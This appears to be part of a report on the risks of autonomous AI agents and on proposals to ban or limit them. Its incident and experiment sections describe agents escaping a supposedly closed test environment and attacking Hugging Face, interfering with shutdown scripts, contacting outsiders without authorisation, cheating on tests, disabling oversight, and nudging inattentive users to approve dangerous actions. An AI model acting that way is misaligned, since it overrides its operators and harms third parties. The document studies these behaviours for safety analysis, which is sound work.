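Permissions and engineering account for most of the damage in the two deletions. A working backup or a read-only account would have made the agent's mistake fairly harmless, even if no one was supervising it. Autonomy also contributed, since a person who had to approve each deletion might have prevented it, but backups and read-only accounts are more reliable, and engineers have known about them for decades.

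Bad engineering explains less of the Hugging Face incident. A conventional testing program given an impossible task would have stopped or returned an error. These agents found a way out, shared it and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. An expert quoted in Scientific American said that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had cheated at a task that people gave it. That description is fair, and it also fits what safety researchers mean by agency. OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same.

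Bouke collected 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent did or attempted something outside its approved limits. In 20 of them the surrounding systems let the action through, and 19 involved an open route to the internet from an environment that was meant to be closed. These counts may overstate the role of weak barriers, because companies are more likely to write a report when an agent succeeds than when a barrier stops it. Only one of the 22 happened in ordinary use, and the rest came from testing and training, where developers deliberately push their systems and keep better records.

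Bouke also separates the agent's contribution to the risk from that of its surroundings. The chance that an agent oversteps on any one attempt at a task is a × b, where a is the chance that it tries to overstep and b is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. If an agent tries to overstep on 2% of attempts and the barrier fails half the time, the chance is 1% per attempt. Better training can lower a and tighter permissions can lower b, and halving either one halves the risk.

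The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. Suppose an agent can never finish its task and has a 1% chance of overstepping on each attempt. If it also has a 9% chance of giving up safely on each attempt, it will eventually overstep in 10% of cases, or 1/(1 + 9). If it never gives up and nobody stops it, it will overstep sooner or later. In one of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times.

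### Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour

Researchers also build artificial situations to see whether agents will act against their operators' wishes. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down. In one of Anthropic's own tests the same year, Claude contacted regulators and the media about apparent wrongdoing without authorisation. Neither test had effects outside the test environment.

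In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some ape researchers reported impressive conversations, but later analysis suggested that the animals were often copying their trainers or responding to cues. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in research on AI "scheming", including reliance on striking anecdotes, a lack of proper control conditions, vague theories, and language that attributes human motives to software. They wanted better experiments, but did not conclude that the risk was imaginary.

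Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the shutdown test with a clearer instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the models stopped interfering. This suggested that the models had interfered because their instructions conflicted, not to protect themselves. Palisade replied with further tests in which some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to. Those results make it less likely that conflicting instructions explain all the interference, but they do not show that the models wanted to survive, since training that strongly rewards finishing tasks could produce the same behaviour.

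Several newer experiments have the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. *The Missing Boundary* is one, because it restored the rule and changed nothing else. In another, which Bouke summarises, researchers gave GPT-5 programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 54% of the tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human, even though nobody was approving each step.

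Controlled experiments have also produced reassuring results. One study, whose researchers fixed their analysis in advance, compared agents that used little computation to reason before acting with agents that used a lot, and found no unauthorised tool use in 840 runs. In OpenAI's data on the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, use of the message board rose from almost zero at the lowest reasoning settings to about 7% at the highest. Bouke suggests the two findings are compatible, because the agents in the 840 runs had tasks they could finish and software that blocked forbidden tools, while many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a way out.

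Many tests still leave out information that would settle such questions. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined, 87 recorded whether agents overstepped or broke the rules of a task, but only 26 fully counted a safe stop as a separate result. In many of the others, an agent that stops safely gets the same score as one that fails.

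## Should fully autonomous agents be built?

None of these experiments or incidents shows how much autonomy makes an agent too dangerous to build. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed an answer in February 2025, before most of these events took place. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They do not object to agents in general, and think semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

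### Five levels and fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues sort systems into levels by how much of a program's flow the model controls. They adapted the levels from a blog post by Hugging Face, where they worked, that introduced a library for building agents.

| Level | What the model decides | A hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It scores a résumé, and the program displays the score |
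| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It sends an application to the engineering recruiter or the sales recruiter |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | It chooses an email template and an address |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and when to stop | It fills six interview slots |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes and runs a program that collects information about applicants from the web |

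Up to the fourth level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block an agent from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can add its own functions and might open a security hole that nobody foresaw.

To compare the levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from marketing, research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They picked out fourteen values that agents might serve or endanger, then judged how more autonomy would affect each one:

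- risk rises with autonomy: flexibility, privacy, safety and security
- the base model already brings a risk, and autonomy increases it: accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust and truthfulness
- autonomy brings both risks and opportunities: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability

Equity and sustainability are also marked as having risks inherited from the base model, which brings the number of values with that mark to seven. Mitchell and colleagues call the benefits and risks for equity "largely inherent" to the base model and say they hold at every level of autonomy. For example, a hiring assistant that produces biased scores is biased even if it only displays them.

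None of the ratings represents a new kind of harm. The discussion of safety mentions "new risks" from actions that are harmless alone but harmful together, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A critic who thinks agents only repeat old harms could accept the whole argument, as long as she agrees that autonomy makes some of those harms worse.

The ratings are weak evidence because they are four people's judgments, not measurements. Two of them also differ between the main text and the appendix, which treats equity as a rising risk and humanlikeness as a mixed one. The values also overlap. Trust is rated a rising risk because of problems with seven of the other values, so the count of nine rising risks out of fourteen includes some problems twice.

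The reasons behind the ratings are more useful. For example, an agent that can use a bank account to make purchases could also empty it. Mitchell and colleagues, who gave that example, noted at the time that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that bought things autonomously. The warning is more relevant now that people let Meta's Muse shop for them. But an agent can empty an account without writing any code. It only needs a payment tool, which puts it at the third or fourth level.

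### Which agents would the ban cover?

The top level in the table covers any system that creates and runs new code. That would include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two of the most popular agents of 2026. Both would count as fully autonomous even if the user approves every command, because the levels depend on what the model controls, not on how closely anyone supervises it.

The definition in the text is narrower because it adds "beyond predefined constraints". While its sandbox works, Codex stays within predefined constraints, so the ban would not apply. It might apply as soon as a user switched the sandbox off.

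Even the narrower definition has two readings. An agent can act beyond constraints because nobody set any, or because it got around the ones it had. The OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face got around theirs, so by the second reading OpenAI had unintentionally built hundreds of fully autonomous agents.

A law could forbid companies from releasing agents with no limits on the code they run. Forbidding agents that can escape their limits would be much harder, because a developer would have to prove in advance that escape was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues say researchers still need to develop methods for verifying this.

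The ban would also not cover the version of the hiring assistant that acts on its own. That version is a multi-step agent, one level below the top of the scale, and it can send 2,900 unchecked rejections without writing any code. Mitchell and colleagues say risk rises along the whole scale, so they would presumably want some control over it, but a company could comply with the ban without changing how it rejects applicants.

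### "No clear benefit"

Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and many foreseeable harms. Taken literally, this conflicts with their appendix, which lists benefits of full autonomy for six of the fourteen values. These benefits include the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. The claim makes more sense if it means that moving from partial to full autonomy adds too little benefit to justify the risk.

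Coding agents are a good test of that claim. Millions of people use them, so letting software write and run code is clearly useful. It is less clear that people gain much by letting an agent run code without limits, since it can do a great deal of programming inside a sandbox. The claim therefore looks wrong if full autonomy just means writing and running code, but fairly plausible if it means doing so without constraints.

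Feng and colleagues describe two situations in which full autonomy might be justified, provided developers can show that one of them holds. In the first, the material is so complex that a user who intervenes makes the result worse. In the second, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes cannot affect anyone outside. The attack on Hugging Face, however, began in an environment that was supposed to be closed.

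Mitchell and colleagues also consider more ambitious arguments for full autonomy. Some researchers hope it will help explain human intelligence or offset human error. Others want artificial general intelligence to help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and expect it to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over general intelligence. People who want the technology would most like to know how much of the hoped-for benefit would remain under that control, but the paper does not try to work this out.

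The paper concludes with a nuclear false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. (The footnote cites an article about a similar scare in 1979.) The example is a strong argument for giving humans a veto over actions that nobody can undo.

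The story is an imperfect analogy for agents, though, because the computers could not launch anything. Like the scoring version of the hiring assistant, they produced a wrong answer that people might have acted on. People could find the mistake because they had a second source of information, and they had the authority to call off the response. A recruiter who sees only the assistant's summary of an applicant has nothing to compare it with.

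Removing a human check can also sometimes make a machine safer. A car's automatic emergency brake would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval. But the brake is a simple device with one job, so we can learn little from it about agents that write code.

### Systems that set their own goals

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach nearly the same conclusion from a different definition. They borrow three levels of autonomy from a 1990 scheme for control systems. A first-level system achieves objectives that people set, a second-level system also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous when it is at the third level and has no "responsible human oversight", whether or not it writes code.

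They give twelve arguments, about risks including human extinction, deception, bias, cyberattacks, job losses and blind trust. Many of these apply to AI of any kind. Their appendix lists fifteen recent examples, including a court case involving ChatGPT, a hacked robot vacuum cleaner and job cuts at Microsoft. None of those three involved software that chose its own objectives.

The incident data that Adewumi and colleagues cite have a similar problem, because they show a rise that wider use and more press coverage explain better than autonomy does. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the number of AI incidents reported in the news stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed above 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT, which was a chatbot at the time, had come out a few months earlier. The most relevant evidence they cite comes from experiments in which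 models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly pushed them to pursue a goal.

They also answer six counterarguments:

- People slow progress down. They reply that removing people would leave them redundant and without a sense of their own value.
- Developers can make AI friendly. Developers already try, they reply, and their training methods can still produce flattery and cheating. Training for helpfulness also works partly against training for harmlessness.
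- Laws and safety tests will prevent harm. They welcome both but say that neither guarantees safety.
- Agents can learn to cooperate with people. A system that can change its goals, they reply, could also stop cooperating.
- A truly autonomous agent must be ethical. They point out that people are autonomous and often behave badly.
- Full autonomy is impossible, because a rational system would never change its final goal. They reply that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a sign of intelligence, and that some models already seem to do it in tests.

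The first reply may not persuade someone waiting for a medical treatment that autonomous research could deliver sooner. The reply about ethics does not answer the counterargument, which relies on Kant's idea that to be autonomous is to act on universal moral principles. A follower of Kant would say that people who behave badly are not acting autonomously. A more effective answer would be that nobody knows how to build a machine that is autonomous in Kant's sense, or how to recognise one.

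Adewumi and colleagues concede that autonomous weapons at the second level, which only adapt to their surroundings, would be enough to threaten humanity if nobody oversaw them responsibly. This weakens their own dividing line, because if they are right, the weapons and the missing oversight matter more than whether the system sets its own goals. The case then depends on what counts as "responsible" oversight, which they leave to developers and others in each field to decide.

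The competing definitions would forbid different things:

| Source | What makes an agent fully autonomous | Coding agent in a sandbox, with every command approved | Hiring assistant that sends letters unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, table | It creates and runs new code | Yes | No |
| Mitchell and colleagues, text | It can write and run code beyond predefined constraints | No, if the sandbox holds | No |
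| Adewumi and colleagues | It develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight | No | No, because the employer set the objective |
| Feng and colleagues | Its user can watch it or shut it off, but cannot otherwise intervene | No | Yes, if the recruiter can do nothing else |

Two people could agree that nobody should build fully autonomous agents and still disagree about whether any given product is one, because they define "fully autonomous" differently. The hiring assistant, which could deny thousands of people a chance at a job, counts as fully autonomous under only one of the four definitions.

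### An AI that only predicts

Bengio wants to avoid the problem by building very capable AI that is not an agent. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in the same 2025 paper in which they warned about loss of control. A short account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describes the intended system as highly intelligent, with little goal-directedness and few ways to act on the world. Bengio's team hopes it could speed up research, check actions that agents propose, and help people develop more powerful AI safely.

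Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in three stages:

1. Software labels the training data to separate claims from facts. If a recruiter's notes call an applicant a poor communicator, the data will record only that the recruiter wrote this. Whether it is true remains an open question. Measurements and mathematical proofs can go in as facts.
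2. Training teaches a predictor to estimate how probable any statement is, given all the data. The target is what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior assumption and updating it on the evidence.
3. Ordinary code puts questions to the predictor and decides what to do with the answers. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how much the release would add to the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a set limit.

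The first stage is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people. An ordinary language model learns to continue text the way people would, including text in which they lie or try to save themselves. The Scientist AI would try to explain a lie rather than imitate it, so it could predict that a person will lie without having any tendency to lie itself.

The training also follows a strict rule never to reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Developers often train chatbots, by contrast, on users' approval, which can teach them to flatter. Under the rule, developers could not even choose between two finished versions of the predictor by seeing which had better effects in the world. They could include those effects in the data for a later version, but only as facts to explain.

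The paper's main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

We group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

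These numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all fit together, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours such a pattern. If C were a billion, the formula would be uninformative. Bengio and colleagues have not fully ruled out that a predictor could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, but they argue it would still need a coordinated pattern of errors to do serious harm.

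The safety result also covers only hidden goals inside the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, prompt injection or agents that use the predictor as a component. An honest predictor may miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The software for the first stage does not exist in finished form, and the paper gives only the requirements it would have to meet.

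Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero now has the money to run some of these experiments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and test core parts of the system at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany.

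### Do useful tools turn into agents?

Even if Scientist AI works as planned, people could turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues themselves explain that someone could ask the system what to do to reach a goal, do it, report what happened and ask again. The same loop turns a language model into an agent, and a programmer could easily automate it.

People would have good commercial reasons to build fully autonomous agents. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems limited to giving information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act and learn from acting. Companies also make AI agentic because their customers want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI extinction risk.

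The rapid spread of Codex and Muse supports the commercial part of the argument. The claim about intelligence is more doubtful, because language models gain much of their ability from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, before they are allowed to act. A predictor might therefore be nearly as intelligent as an agent and still sell badly, because customers want software that does tasks for them, such as booking a flight.

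A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, suggests that an advisory system might recommend its own autonomy. If a company asks the system how best to reach a goal with the company's resources, the system is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. Despite the post's title, the argument doesn't require the system to want anything. An employer might ask an honest predictor how to fill vacancies fastest, and the correct answer might be to connect the predictor to the mailbox and let it work alone. To keep the predictor in an advisory role, the employer would have to reject good advice.

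LawZero says that "agentic extensions" of Scientist AI are a current direction of its research. This is consistent with the original plan, which allowed separate code to take actions while the predictor checked them. But the formal result does not cover the combination of predictor and agent, so Scientist AI cannot replace rules about what agents may do. It could still make those rules easier to enforce, since a checker with no interest in the outcome is a better judge of an agent's actions than the agent itself. Because people could turn the predictor into an unguarded agent, Bengio and colleagues call for security measures and legal rules as well as technical measures.

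### Limits instead of a ban

Many people who accept that agents are risky would rather limit what each one may do than forbid a whole class of them. ExxonMobil's scheme and Fenoglio's "delegated human agency" both take this approach. An employer following it might let the hiring assistant send invitations by itself, but not rejections, because a mistaken invitation wastes only an hour.

Limits of this kind apply to the hiring assistant whether or not anyone calls it fully autonomous. They also allow research in contained environments, which a ban on developing fully autonomous agents might stop. A ban would be hard to enforce against individuals, because the code that runs a model in a loop is simple to write. It would be easier to enforce against companies, since a law could keep a product out of app stores even if hobbyists kept building it at home.

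Limits on an agent's autonomy work only if someone sets them and they stay in place. A company that wants to sell a convenient product has reason to set loose limits and to relax them a little more each year. A flat ban on fully autonomous agents is harder to weaken through exceptions.

For some uses, people can combine the two approaches. Adewumi and colleagues cite an open letter in which more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control. The ban would forbid one use, killing people without such control, however simple the software is. It is easier to defend than a ban on agents that write code, because the harm is irreversible and the forbidden act is fairly clear.

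Feng and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for managing autonomy by degrees. It builds on their five user roles, which range from operator (level one) to observer (level five) and differ in how much control the user keeps. For example, an operator or a collaborator can take over the work at any time, while a consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over.

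They suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, should issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and evidence that it never exceeds that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. A significant change would require a new certificate, so an employer that connected its certified hiring assistant to the payroll, for example, might need one.

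To find an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached the pass mark, it would be at level five. If it failed, a tester would repeat the tasks and give it approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until it passed. But an agent that usually fails needs a lot of help, so it could get a low level even if it never asks permission and an employer could leave it running all night. The test therefore makes the autonomy level depend partly on capability, although Feng and colleagues had taken care to separate the two.

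A regulator could also learn little from a certificate about how much harm an agent could do. An assistant that books meeting rooms and one that stops benefit payments could both have certificates for level four. The regulator would also need to know what is at stake and what each agent is permitted to do.

### When people approve without reading

Mitchell and colleagues recommend partial autonomy instead, but it is safer than full autonomy only if the human oversight works. Feng and colleagues describe two agents that try to earn money, one of which succeeds alone while the other needs a single approval from its user. The second would seem much safer in a test that measures only whether an agent can do the job alone, but the two are about equally risky if the user simply clicks "approve". They also warn that an agent with the wrong goals could exploit an inattentive user by gradually persuading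 her to approve more dangerous actions.

Testers in the Anthropic experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so an agent that was officially only partly autonomous was close to fully autonomous in practice. This kind of approval can be worse than openly leaving the agent alone, because managers may assume that someone has checked the work, and the person who approved the command may get the blame.

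An employer could use the same reviewer much better by having her read a small random sample carefully. Suppose the hiring assistant has 2,900 rejection letters ready to send and 5% of them are wrong. If the mail program holds the letters while the recruiter reads a random 60, she has a 95% chance of reading at least one wrong letter. If she recognises only half of the wrong letters she reads, she still has about a 78% chance of noticing a problem, and she can then stop the whole batch. At two minutes a letter, reading the sample takes two hours, compared with twelve working days for all 2,900.

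Checking a sample catches common mistakes but usually misses rare ones. If one of the 2,900 letters has another applicant's medical records attached, a sample of 60 has about a 2% chance of including it. Reliably preventing that leak requires a fixed limit, such as a mail program that cannot open the employer's medical records folder, no matter who approves the letter.
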